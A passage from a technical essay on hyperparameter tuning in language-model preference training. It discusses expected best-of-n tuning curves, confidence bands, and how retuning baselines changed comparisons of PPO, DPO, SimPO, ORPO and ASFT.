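For the invented methods A and B and a budget of four, there are 70 possible sets of four runs. The top run is the best in 35 of them, the second in 20, the third in 10, the fourth in 4 and the fifth in 1. For A this gives

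$$
\frac{35\times60+20\times52+10\times50+4\times45+1\times40}{70}=\frac{3860}{70}=55.1
$$

The same weights give 57.2 for B. The full curves are:

| Configurations tried | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8 | **54.4** |
| 2 | 49.8 | **56.0** |
| 3 | 53.0 | **56.8** |
| 4 | 55.1 | **57.2** |
| 5 | 56.7 | **57.5** |
| 6 | **57.9** | 57.7 |
| 7 | **59.0** | 57.9 |
| 8 | **60.0** | 58.0 |

B is the better choice for up to five tries, and A is better for six or more. For someone with a known budget, this comparison is more useful than the peak or the median, because each of those gives the same ranking whatever the budget.

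The crossover point depends heavily on one run. The unbiased formula always gives the best run a weight of n/N, so A's score of 60 has 75% of the weight at six tries. If that run had scored 59, A would take the lead at seven tries instead of six, and if it had scored below 58, A would never lead. Neither formula removes the luck in the best scores, so retraining the best configurations with new seeds is as important here as it is for a peak.

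### The choice between the two estimators

With the original formula, B stays ahead at every budget up to eight tries. At eight, the estimates are 56.9 for A and 57.5 for B, even though A's best run is two points higher. Tang and colleagues found the same kind of error in a simulation based on real runs. They ran two document classifiers about 150 times each. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, and the other was an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. They fitted a smooth distribution to each set of scores so they could simulate many sweeps and compare the estimates with the true curves. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after enough search. With sweeps of 25 runs, the original formula on average ranked the MLP higher at budgets of 20 to 25, where the LSTM was better.

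Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that an unbiased estimate can still be further from the truth if it varies more from sweep to sweep. In simulated sweeps of 30 runs, the original formula had the lowest mean squared error. They also took 100 real runs each of a convolutional network and a simpler linear classifier, repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 runs of each, and ranked the two methods with each formula. They ranked the worse method higher more often with the unbiased formula, so they recommended the original one.

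However, this ranking test used n equal to the number of runs drawn. The unbiased formula then gives all its weight to the best run, so its estimate is that run's score. The test therefore shows that ranking methods by their best runs leads to more mistakes than ranking them by a summary that also uses lower scores, but it doesn't show that the unbiased formula ranks methods badly at smaller budgets.

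The convolutional network also led at every budget in their data. Giving extra weight to lower-scoring runs could only help there, because the ranking was the same among those runs. When the curves cross, as they did for Tang and colleagues, the other method does better among the lower-scoring runs, and the extra weight can reverse the correct order. The unbiased formula is therefore better for finding a crossover. The choice of formula matters little when the sweep is much larger than the budget of interest, because the two formulas then give nearly the same curve.

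### Confidence bands for a tuning curve

A tuning curve plots the best score against the number of tries. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, showed how unreliable a curve from a small sweep can be. They drew two samples of 25 runs from the same MLP and LSTM data. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 13 tries by the unbiased formula and after 20 by the original one. In the other, the LSTM never caught up by either formula. The results varied much more between samples than between formulas.

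Researchers often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs many times. It works poorly for a maximum because no resample can contain a score above the best one observed. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 50 runs, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20 runs.

Lourie and colleagues built bands that contain the whole true curve with the stated probability, under the assumption that the runs are independent random draws and the scores are continuous. The calculation has four steps:

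1. Sort the scores and consider each run's true percentile, which is the share of the whole search space that scores no higher. These percentiles follow known distributions, whatever the scores look like. For the best of N runs, the probability that the true percentile is below p is pᴺ.
2. Choose a range for every run's percentile so that all the ranges are correct together with, say, 80% probability.
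3. Raise the limits to the power n, which turns limits for one draw into limits for the best of n draws.
4. Read off the median, which is the score that half of all searches with n tries would reach.

They recommend the median over the mean because it is simple to interpret and because a tiny chance of an extreme score can make the mean arbitrarily large. The median also converts easily to percentiles. The best of n random tries has an even chance of beating the 0.5^(1/n) quantile, which is the 71st percentile for two tries, the 79th for three and the 93rd for ten. A 75th-percentile run is therefore about what a user can expect after two or three tries.

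The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of tries the curve covers. At 80% confidence, each try takes about 6.25 runs, so a curve that covers six tries needs about 38 runs per method and one that covers 20 needs 125. With 50 runs, the confidence bands have to allow for the best run being only at about the 92nd percentile of the search space. About half of all searches with eight tries would beat that percentile, so from about eight tries onwards the data give no upper bound on the median best result.

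By this rule, the 50 runs per classifier in the sentiment example are enough to estimate results for up to about eight tries, so the reported crossover at ten lies just outside that range. The eight runs of methods A and B are enough for only the first try. If a user would consider only those eight configurations, the table is still an exact average over the possible searches, apart from noise in the scores. But if they are a sample from a wider space, the crossover at six is little more than a guess.

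Even within the covered range, the bands may be too wide to separate two similar methods. Lourie and colleagues suggest grading the evidence by what holds over a substantial part of the curve. The evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap. With 48 runs each, the language model DeBERTaV3 was better than its predecessor DeBERTa at every budget, and the evidence was strong. Detecting a gap as small as the one between the best DPO and SimPO runs would probably take many more runs.

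The bands can also test whether a hyperparameter is worth tuning. After adjusting for compute, Lourie and colleagues found weak evidence that training DeBERTaV3 for its default three epochs (passes through the data) was better than searching between one and four. A similar test for SimPO would compare a search over β and γ with a search over β alone, with γ fixed at a published value.

### The shape of scores near the optimum

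Needing six runs for every try is expensive when each run trains a large model. A way to reduce the number is to assume something about how scores behave near the best configuration. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, assume that the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best configuration, as any smooth function approximately does near its minimum. Configurations whose loss is within ε of the best then fill a small ellipsoid. Its width in each direction is proportional to the square root of ε, so the probability that a random draw lands inside it is

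$$
P(\text{loss within }\varepsilon\text{ of the best})\approx c\,\varepsilon^{d/2}
$$

Here c is a constant and d is the effective number of hyperparameters, which counts only the directions in which the loss changes near the optimum. To halve the typical remaining gap, a user needs about 2^(d/2) times as many tries, which is 1.4 times as many if d is 1, twice as many if d is 2 and four times as many if d is 4. An extra hyperparameter therefore makes a method harder to tune only if it matters near the optimum. For example, if SimPO's scores hardly change with γ near the optimum, having to choose γ makes SimPO only slightly harder to tune.

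Scores also vary with the random seed, so the full model adds normally distributed noise to this curve. Lourie and colleagues tested this model with 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning DeBERTaV3 and training an image classifier. The model fitted the best 34% to 57% of the scores. They also retrained selected image-classifier configurations 128 times each. The spread between seeds was larger for bad configurations but nearly constant among the better ones, which supports the assumption about noise. The fitted model estimates the average score of the best possible configuration separately from the seed noise, so it partly corrects for lucky runs.

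With 48 runs, the bands that make no assumption about shape had no upper limit after eight tries, while those based on the fitted model kept theirs past 48. The fitted model saves runs only if it is right, and the researchers choose by eye where the simple shape begins. None of the three settings was preference training, so the assumption would need testing there first. In that setting, a low β can make DPO unstable close to its best scores.

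Larger models may be easier to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran random hyperparameter searches for pretraining language models of different sizes. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% for a model with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for one with 134 million. At those rates, a 90% chance of finding a configuration that good takes 28 random tries with the smaller model and seven with the larger one.

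If preference training behaved the same way, differences in ease of tuning would matter less for large models. That is far from established, since these models are tiny by current standards and pretraining loss doesn't measure answer quality. Mahadik and colleagues found a wide gap between DPO configurations in a model about 30 times as large as the 134-million-parameter one.

### Users do not draw at random

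The main objection to expected best-of-n is that people don't tune by drawing settings at random. They start from published values, change what seems most likely to help and stop when the results are good enough. The curve therefore understates the results an informed user will get, and by different amounts for different methods.

The choice of search range can change the number of tries at which one method overtakes another, even if the scores stay the same. Suppose users know enough to rule out the worst four configurations of both A and B. Expected best-of-2 is then 55.7 for A and 57.3 for B, but best-of-3 is 58.0 and 57.8, so A takes the lead at three tries instead of six. If users can do this only for B, because it is the older method, A does not lead until the seventh try. In the sentiment example, suppose that all good network runs had learning rates between 1e-4 and 1e-2. That range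 covers two of the five orders of magnitude searched, so four in ten random draws would fall there. If someone searched only that range, the network might overtake logistic regression after about four tries.

Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, because well-understood models have better search ranges and the past experience behind those ranges is hard to measure. Giving each model the same number of tries does not solve this problem. They want researchers to report the experiments they have already run and the ranges they searched, which was rare at the time. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-research conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% gave the search ranges.

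Lourie and colleagues defend random search as a way to measure how hard a method is to tune, even if users later find their final settings with a different search algorithm. Random search is easy to repeat, whereas manual tuning depends on who does it. They agree that a small enough search space makes any method look easy to tune, and recommend choosing ranges by experience because people tune that way in practice. This defence is reasonable if the researchers comparing two methods know both well. It is weaker if they have spent months on their own method and only days on the baseline, since they will probably know where to search only for their own.

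Some evidence suggests that random draws are a fair model of very short automated searches. In simulations based on their DPO runs, Mahadik and colleagues found no detectable difference, at a budget of about two full runs, between random search and adaptive methods, which use earlier results to choose new configurations. The budget usually ran out before the adaptive methods had begun to use those results. The simulations are not evidence about searches by a person who starts with good published values.

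The objection is strongest when readers use the curve to predict their own results. For comparing methods, the curve is more useful if researchers calculate it for several plausible ranges, such as the full sweep and the part close to published settings. This requires no new training if the sweep has enough runs in the narrower range. A ranking that holds across these ranges is unlikely to depend on what users already know.

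The points of a grid are evenly spaced, not drawn independently, so the confidence bands don't strictly apply. The unbiased formula still gives the exact average best result for someone who picks n different points of that grid at random, but it doesn't measure how well the grid represents the values between and beyond its points.

### Tuning curves in alignment research

No alignment paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare methods by expected best-of-n, although a curve showing this could easily go unnoticed in an appendix. The closest example is a plot by Mahadik and colleagues of regret against search time. It compares search algorithms only for DPO, using simulated searches over surfaces fitted to their runs, so it cannot show whether another alignment method needs less tuning.

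Outside alignment training, *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025) plots the results of simulated random searches with up to 15 tries for a text generation method. The curves show the improvement over the first draw when one hyperparameter varies and the others stay at their defaults. They help show which hyperparameter is worth tuning, but would be misleading for comparing methods. Between one try and four, A improves by 11.4 points and B by 2.8, yet B is better at four tries.

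Some alignment papers publish enough data for readers to calculate the curves. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists the settings and highest reward gains from its sweeps of PPO and GRPO, a related reinforcement-learning method. Its main text shows only the runs with the highest gains among those with smooth learning curves. Readers could put the remaining runs into the unbiased formula, though small sweeps would support conclusions about only the first few tries.

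The sweep by Ahrabian and colleagues would also be a good candidate. SimPO led at both the 75th percentile and the peak, so nothing suggests that the two curves cross between about three tries and the full sweep. Comparing both methods at the same n would remove the advantage of SimPO's larger grid and show how much of its lead remains for users who can do only ten or twenty runs.

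## Baselines that improved when they were retuned: PPO and DPO

In the comparisons so far, researchers searched for good hyperparameters for every method. If they tune only the new method, the baseline may score far below its best. PPO, the reinforcement-learning method that DPO was designed to replace, lost to DPO in 2023 but beat it a year later, after other researchers had improved PPO's settings and code. DPO has since become the usual baseline for newer methods, so its scores may also be too low.

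### A best run against an arbitrary run

The inventors of the hypothetical methods A and B can each find their own method better by tuning it more than the other. If A's inventors try all eight configurations of A and pick one configuration of B at random, they will report 60 for A and, on average, 54.4 for B. If B's inventors do the reverse, they will report 58 for B and, on average, 43.8 for A.

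Comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline can show a gain even when both sides use the same method. Method A's best run beats its average run by 16.2 points, while method B's best run beats its average by only 3.6. Methods whose scores vary widely between configurations therefore lose the most when used as untuned baselines.

The baseline usually uses a default configuration. This may be close to the best configuration for the new model or among the worst, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

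Readers can spot some poorly tuned baselines without any extra training by comparing each baseline's score with that of the SFT model it started from. With a small enough learning rate, preference training leaves the SFT model almost unchanged, so a wide search should always find a run that scores about as well. If a baseline scores far below the SFT model, its score is not the best the method can do.

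### PPO in the original DPO paper

PPO has more parts to tune than DPO. At each step, the language model writes answers to a batch of prompts and a reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, predicts the score. The difference between the actual and predicted scores is the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits the size of each change. The user has to choose learning rates for the language model and the critic, a batch size, a strength for the KL penalty and a way of scaling rewards and advantages.

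Rafailov and colleagues tuned PPO most carefully in their smallest experiment, which trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They tried four targets for PPO's KL divergence and four values of β for DPO, as part of a sweep of 22 runs across all methods. They also modified a standard PPO implementation to normalise the rewards, tuned its hyperparameters further and used 1,024 samples per step. DPO still achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

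*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* compares DPO and PPO on summarising Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to judge each model's summaries against human-written ones. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, and PPO's in 57%. The paper describes DPO's result as better than PPO's "best-case performance", but this means PPO's result at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A user sets the temperature after training, so this was not a search over training configurations. DPO had little tuning either, since the paper reports no meaningful tuning of its β.

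For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues took a ready-made PPO model. They could find no prompt or temperature at which it did better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model without preference training. We can learn little about PPO from a model that fails this check. They instead used the best of 128 sampled answers, chosen by a reward model, as a rough proxy for PPO's performance.

Neither DPO nor PPO had a large hyperparameter search, so unequal tuning does not explain DPO's win in 2023. The experiments are good evidence that DPO gives good results with little effort, but much weaker evidence of how well PPO can perform.

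### Three changes to PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started from an existing PPO implementation with a batch size of 64 and made three changes, one after another:

- **Advantage normalisation** rescales the advantages, typically to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each batch. This keeps updates a similar size when the scale of the rewards varies.
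- **A larger batch**, with a default of 512 answers, gives a more reliable estimate of which changes would help.
- **A moving reference model** slowly follows the model in training, through an exponential moving average of its parameters. The KL penalty then discourages sudden changes but allows a larger total change.

They tested each version with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF dialogues, and with the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. The dialogue scores come from an OpenAssistant reward model they did not use in training. The APPS scores are the percentage of problems that at least one of five programs solves, and the CodeContests scores allow 1,000 programs. Iterative DPO repeats DPO on answers the model wrote, with new labels from a reward model or from the programs' test results.

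| Version | HH-RLHF | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | **0.718** | **44.4** | **18.0** | **9.1** | **21.4** |
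| DPO | 0.611 | – | – | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | – |

On dialogue, the three changes barely affected the ranking. PPO was already ahead of both versions of DPO without the changes, which together added only 0.012, about a ninth of PPO's final lead over DPO. Something else, such as the starting model or the rest of the PPO implementation, must explain the contrast with the failed dialogue model of 2023.

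On APPS, the first version of PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from, and it did worse than iterative DPO at all three difficulty levels. Adding advantage normalisation alone put PPO ahead of iterative DPO at every level.

Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the most significant benefit. Their APPS figures do not fit this well, because advantage normalisation added 20.1 points on introductory problems and the larger batch added 4.2. However, they added the changes in a fixed order, so the earlier change may have fixed a problem that the later one would also have fixed. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a run with the larger batch and no advantage normalisation.

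Batch size may matter more for code than for dialogue because the two are rewarded differently. On APPS, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no correct program 53% of the time, which leaves the model no success to learn from. With a batch of 512, this happens less than 1% of the time. A reward model for dialogue gives every answer a graded score, so even a small batch contains useful differences.

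Only one of the three changes, the batch size, is an ordinary hyperparameter. Advantage normalisation changes the code, though it is common in other uses of reinforcement learning, and the moving reference changes the objective. The reversal on APPS therefore came mostly from the implementation, at least in the order the changes were tested. A researcher who swept only the learning rate and β of the original code might never have found it.

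### How well Xu and colleagues tuned DPO

DPO had the smaller hyperparameter search in this comparison. For their main results, Xu and colleagues fixed DPO's β at 0.1 and its learning rate at 1e-6, and swept only the batch size. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score.

DPO's programming results suggest that it was poorly tuned for those tasks. Iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at every APPS difficulty level with all three sizes of Code Llama. On CodeContests, ordinary DPO produced no correct programs after one pass through the training data, and much of its output was meaningless code. With ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,000 generated programs, the SFT model solved 15.2% of the CodeContests problems and the PPO model solved 22.4%. A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint would probably have kept DPO near the SFT model's score.

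If DPO had merely matched the SFT model, PPO would still have led by 5.8 points instead of 10.2 on introductory APPS problems, and by 7.2 instead of 22.4 on CodeContests.

A small sweep over β gives better evidence for PPO because it does not depend on either method's best run. On HH-RLHF, PPO scored 0.629 to 0.720 across four values of β from 0 to 0.2, while DPO scored 0.597 to 0.611 across three values from 0.05 to 0.2, so PPO's worst run beat DPO's best. PPO's worst run also beat DPO's best on APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, where PPO solved 13.0% to 15.1% of problems and DPO solved 12.0% to 12.6%. But Xu and colleagues did not vary DPO's learning rate along with β, and they tried no β below 0.05 for DPO, although others have found good DPO runs at lower values.

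The direct comparisons of answers are less conclusive. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 dialogue prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. That 12-point lead has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance. Human raters gave PPO a similar lead, 45% to 29%.

The training data could also change which method did better. In some SafeRLHF pairs both answers are safe, and in others both are unsafe. With every pair included, PPO's answers were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's 71.8%. After Xu and colleagues removed the pairs with two unsafe answers, both models became more helpful, and PPO still led on helpfulness and safety. When they also removed the pairs with two safe answers, DPO led on both measures. PPO's reward model could then learn only about safety, and the trained model often refused to answer. This reversal, which came from changing the data and not the hyperparameters,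 is an exception to their conclusion that PPO does better in every experiment.

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO also has a limitation that tuning cannot remove. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the SFT model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. In the only preference pair, the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the second answer has zero probability, even if the model now gives the third answer 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty rules this out, because it is infinite for an answer that the SFT model never gives.

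The example is correct, but it describes the exact minimum of the loss. In practice, training stops well before reaching that minimum, and the learning rate and the number of passes through the data affect how far the model drifts towards answers outside the dataset, so the limitation is also a reason to tune DPO carefully.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) extends the comparison to a wide range of datasets and evaluations. It also studies whether better reward models and different training prompts improve PPO. Ordinary DPO has no separate reward model or prompt set, so PPO users can improve two components that DPO users don't have. However, DPO needs less compute and engineering work, which a comparison of each method's best result doesn't show.

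### DPO as the baseline for SimPO

By 2024, DPO was the method that new alignment methods tried to outperform. Meng and colleagues warned that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning, which could have made baselines score lower than they were capable of. They did not name the papers or estimate how much lower the baselines had scored. They also noticed that the learning rate had a large effect on scores and that its best value differed between methods.

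They responded by searching for settings separately for each method. In preliminary experiments, they tried batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three passes through the data. A batch size of 128 and a single pass generally seemed to work best for all methods, so they fixed these. They then searched four learning rates for every method (3e-7, 5e-7, 6e-7 and 1e-6), along with the settings in the table below. In the table, λ weights one part of a loss against another, τ controls the strength of the preference signal in IPO, and α sets a correction for length. The last column assumes that they tried every combination.

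| Method | Values searched | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 |
| CPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 |
| KTO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 |
| IPO | τ: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 16 |
| RRHF | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 10 | 16 |
| ORPO | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 16 |
| R-DPO | α: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1; β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 48 |
| SimPO | β: 2, 2.5; γ: 0.3, 0.5, 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 48 |
| SLiC-HF | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 10; margin: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 64 |

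They also tried to improve the baselines in ways other than tuning hyperparameters. ORPO can start from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, but they started it from the same SFT model as the other methods because this gave better results. In one of the four settings, they chose the sampling temperature that worked best for DPO and used it for every method, which if anything favoured DPO.

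SimPO still scored higher than DPO in all four settings. The table gives the selected SimPO configuration and both methods' length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 and uncorrected scores on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts.

| Setting | SimPO's β, γ and learning rate | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0, 1.6, 3e-7 | 15.1 | **21.5** | 10.4 | **16.6** |
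| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5, 0.3, 5e-7 | 26.8 | **32.1** | 16.3 | **21.0** |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0, 1.0, 6e-7 | 18.2 | **22.0** | 15.9 | **23.4** |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5, 1.4, 1e-6 | 40.3 | **44.7** | 32.6 | **33.8** |

Each of the four learning rates was the best for SimPO in exactly one setting, which supports the paper's advice to tune the learning rate. The best Mistral-Base run used the lowest β, the highest γ and the lowest learning rate in the grid. A better run may lie outside the grid, so even SimPO, the new method, may not have reached its peak in that setting.

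In Meng and colleagues' study, SimPO still outperformed DPO after tuning, but tuning made DPO a stronger baseline than many of its successors. Because they ran a real hyperparameter search for DPO, their result is much better evidence for SimPO than a comparison with a default DPO run would have been.

### A two-stage search and the combinations it misses

A full grid needs more training runs as the ranges widen, so some researchers tune one hyperparameter at a time. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used such a search in *Pre-DPO* to compare DPO and SimPO with their own method. Pre-DPO trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then trains the original SFT model with DPO, using the first trained model as the reference.

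For DPO, they fixed the learning rate at 6e-7 and tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1. They then tried the two best values with four other learning rates, from 3e-7 to 1e-6. This covers 7 + 2 × 4 = 15 of the 35 combinations in the full grid. The 20 untried combinations pair the five rejected β values with the four other learning rates. For SimPO, the same procedure covers 20 of 60 combinations and misses 40. The paper's main text instead describes keeping only the best setting after the first stage, which would leave 24 combinations untried for DPO and 44 for SimPO.

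The search works well if the best β is about the same at every learning rate. It can fail if the two interact, as they probably do in DPO. Suppose the full results for three values of β and two learning rates were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Learning rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6e-7 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| 1e-6 | 24 | 29 | 33 |

The first stage would eliminate a β of 0.1 because it does worst at a learning rate of 6e-7. The second stage would then try only the other two values at 1e-6, and the best score found would be 30 instead of 33. A higher β can be the right choice at a higher learning rate because it limits the extra movement. Repeating the first stage at the new learning rate would catch this but require a few more runs.

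Pre-DPO improved on the corresponding DPO or SimPO model by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, but it needed more search. A user has to find a good DPO run first and then tune the second round of training, so at 15 runs per search, Pre-DPO takes 30 runs and plain DPO takes 15. Pan and colleagues partly address this with a DPO baseline trained for two passes through the data, which matches the compute of one Pre-DPO run. Pre-DPO still scored higher, by 1.5 points on one model and 4.1 on another, but this comparison leaves out the compute spent on the second search.

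Their baselines also provide a later comparison of DPO and SimPO, with a wider range of β for DPO than Meng and colleagues had used:

| Setting | DPO's β and learning rate | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | 0.005, 1e-6 | 10.5 | **13.1** | 10.6 | **11.7** |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.05, 6e-7 | **36.3** | 33.8 | **30.6** | 28.1 |
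| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.005, 8e-7 | 24.8 | **34.7** | 33.1 | **38.1** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.01, 5e-7 | **52.2** | 51.7 | **62.9** | 62.4 |

SimPO led on the two Base models, and DPO led slightly on the two Instruct models. The wider search is unlikely to explain DPO's lead, because both of its winning configurations were within the ranges that Meng and colleagues searched. Pan and colleagues suggest that the data made the difference. They generated new training answers with the Instruct models themselves, and the preferred and rejected answers were closer in length, so SimPO's length normalisation had less to correct. They also labelled the pairs with the stronger reward model that Meng and colleagues had used in the comparison where DPO and SimPO tied on raw win rate.

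The results for the Base models are harder to interpret because DPO did best on both with a β of 0.005, the lowest value in the range and half the lowest that Meng and colleagues had tried. DPO might do better still with a lower β, and SimPO's 9.9-point lead on Qwen2.5-7B-Base might then shrink. SimPO's best runs also used the higher of its two β values in every setting and the highest learning rate in three of the four. A few more runs outside these ranges would show whether either method could score higher.

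## Many methods compared at their tuned peaks

To keep poor tuning from hiding how good a baseline is, researchers can search for good settings for every method and compare only the best runs. Two studies did this on a large scale. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight preference-training losses. In their largest chat experiment, three losses scored about as well as DPO and four did worse. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared a wider set that includes reinforcement-learning methods, but searched each method's settings more coarsely.

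### Splitting ORPO and ASFT into two stages

DPO starts from an SFT model, but ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) normally start from a pretrained model. They do both kinds of training at once by adding a preference term to the SFT loss, and neither uses a reference model. Both preference terms depend on the odds of an answer. If p(y) is the model's average probability per token for an answer y (a geometric mean), the log-odds are o(y) = log[p(y)/(1 − p(y))], and the losses on one pair are

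$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} &= -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(o(y_w) - o(y_l)\big)\\[4pt]
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} &= -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \big[\log \sigma(o(y_w)) + \log \sigma(-o(y_l))\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term of each loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. ORPO's preference term compares the two answers, while ASFT's has a separate part for each. Because σ(o(y)) equals p(y), those parts simplify to −log p(y_w) and −log(1 − p(y_l)), the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier.

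Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning into a separate stage and then trained on the preference term alone. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using the UltraFeedback preference dataset for both stages. The AlpacaEval 2 scores here and below are length-corrected win rates.

| Training | ORPO: AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO: Arena-Hard | ASFT: AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the pretrained model | 14.8 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
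| SFT first, then the full loss | 13.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT first, then the preference term alone | **24.1** | **15.3** | **16.4** | **10.6** |

DPO scored 23.4 and 17.5 in the same setting, close to two-stage ORPO and still ahead of ASFT. The middle row shows that a separate SFT stage did not help by itself. The scores rose only when the second stage omitted the fine-tuning term.

The search covered 24 configurations for the one-stage versions (three learning rates, four values of λ, and one or two passes through the data) but only three learning rates for the two-stage versions, so extra tuning does not explain the two-stage lead. However, the best one-stage runs used a λ of 1, the highest value in the grid, so a stronger preference term might have closed part of the gap.

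### The gains from adding β

DPO has a tunable parameter β that the original ORPO and ASFT lack. Gorbatovski and colleagues added it to both methods by multiplying all log-odds in the preference term by β. ORPO's preference term then has the same form as the DPO loss, with log-odds in place of log-ratios. Setting β to 1 recovers the original version of either method.

On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, the best β beat a β of 1 at its own best learning rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. For Llama 3.2 3B trained to summarise Reddit posts, tuning β raised the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a GPT-4 model, by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

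ASFT's tuned win rate on summaries was 87.2%, so it must have been about 44% with the original β of 1. The SFT model won 35.6% and tuned DPO won 91.2%. A comparison at the original β would have suggested that ASFT hardly works for summarisation, when it only needed a different β.

Tuning β could not have lowered either score, because the search included β = 1 and the best of several runs cannot be worse than one of them. Each AlpacaEval 2 score has an uncertainty of about 0.8, so luck in picking the highest score could account for a little of ORPO's 3.5-point gain, but it could not explain ASFT's gain of 43 points.

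ASFT may have gained more because of how its gradient depends on β. ASFT raises the preferred answer's log-odds with a force proportional to 1 − σ(βo(y_w)) and lowers the rejected answer's with a force proportional to σ(βo(y_l)). Suppose both answers have a probability of 0.9 per token. With a β of 1, the two forces are 0.1 and 0.9, so training mostly pushes the rejected answer down. With a β of 0.001, both are within 0.001 of 0.5. ORPO always applies equal forces to the two log-odds, and Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that the ASFT and ORPO gradients align in direction as β approaches zero. The best β for ASFT on summaries was 0.001, so tuned ASFT did well there by becoming, in effect, ORPO with a very low β.

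They prove a similar result for the methods that resemble DPO. As β approaches zero, the gradients of five other losses in the study line up with DPO's. For SimPO, which is length-normalised, this holds exactly only if the two answers have the same length. The losses differ mainly in how they slow learning once the model has begun to separate good answers from bad ones.

### Peak scores of eight losses

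With the two changes in place, all eight methods started from the same SFT model and had a β to tune. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with four learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6. They skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO on the Llama models because performance was already falling as the rate decreased. For SimPO on the 8B model, they used only 6e-7, the rate Meng and colleagues had chosen for similar data, and fixed the ratio of γ to β at 0.5. All the experiments took 651 GPU-days in total.

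The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback. The number of configurations is the number of β values times the number of learning rates.

| Method | Type of loss | Configurations | AlpacaEval 2: best run | AlpacaEval 2: mean of best three | Arena-Hard: tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | **28.3** | 25.7 | 20.9 |
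| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.2 | **27.1** | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.7 | 27.0 | **21.5** |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
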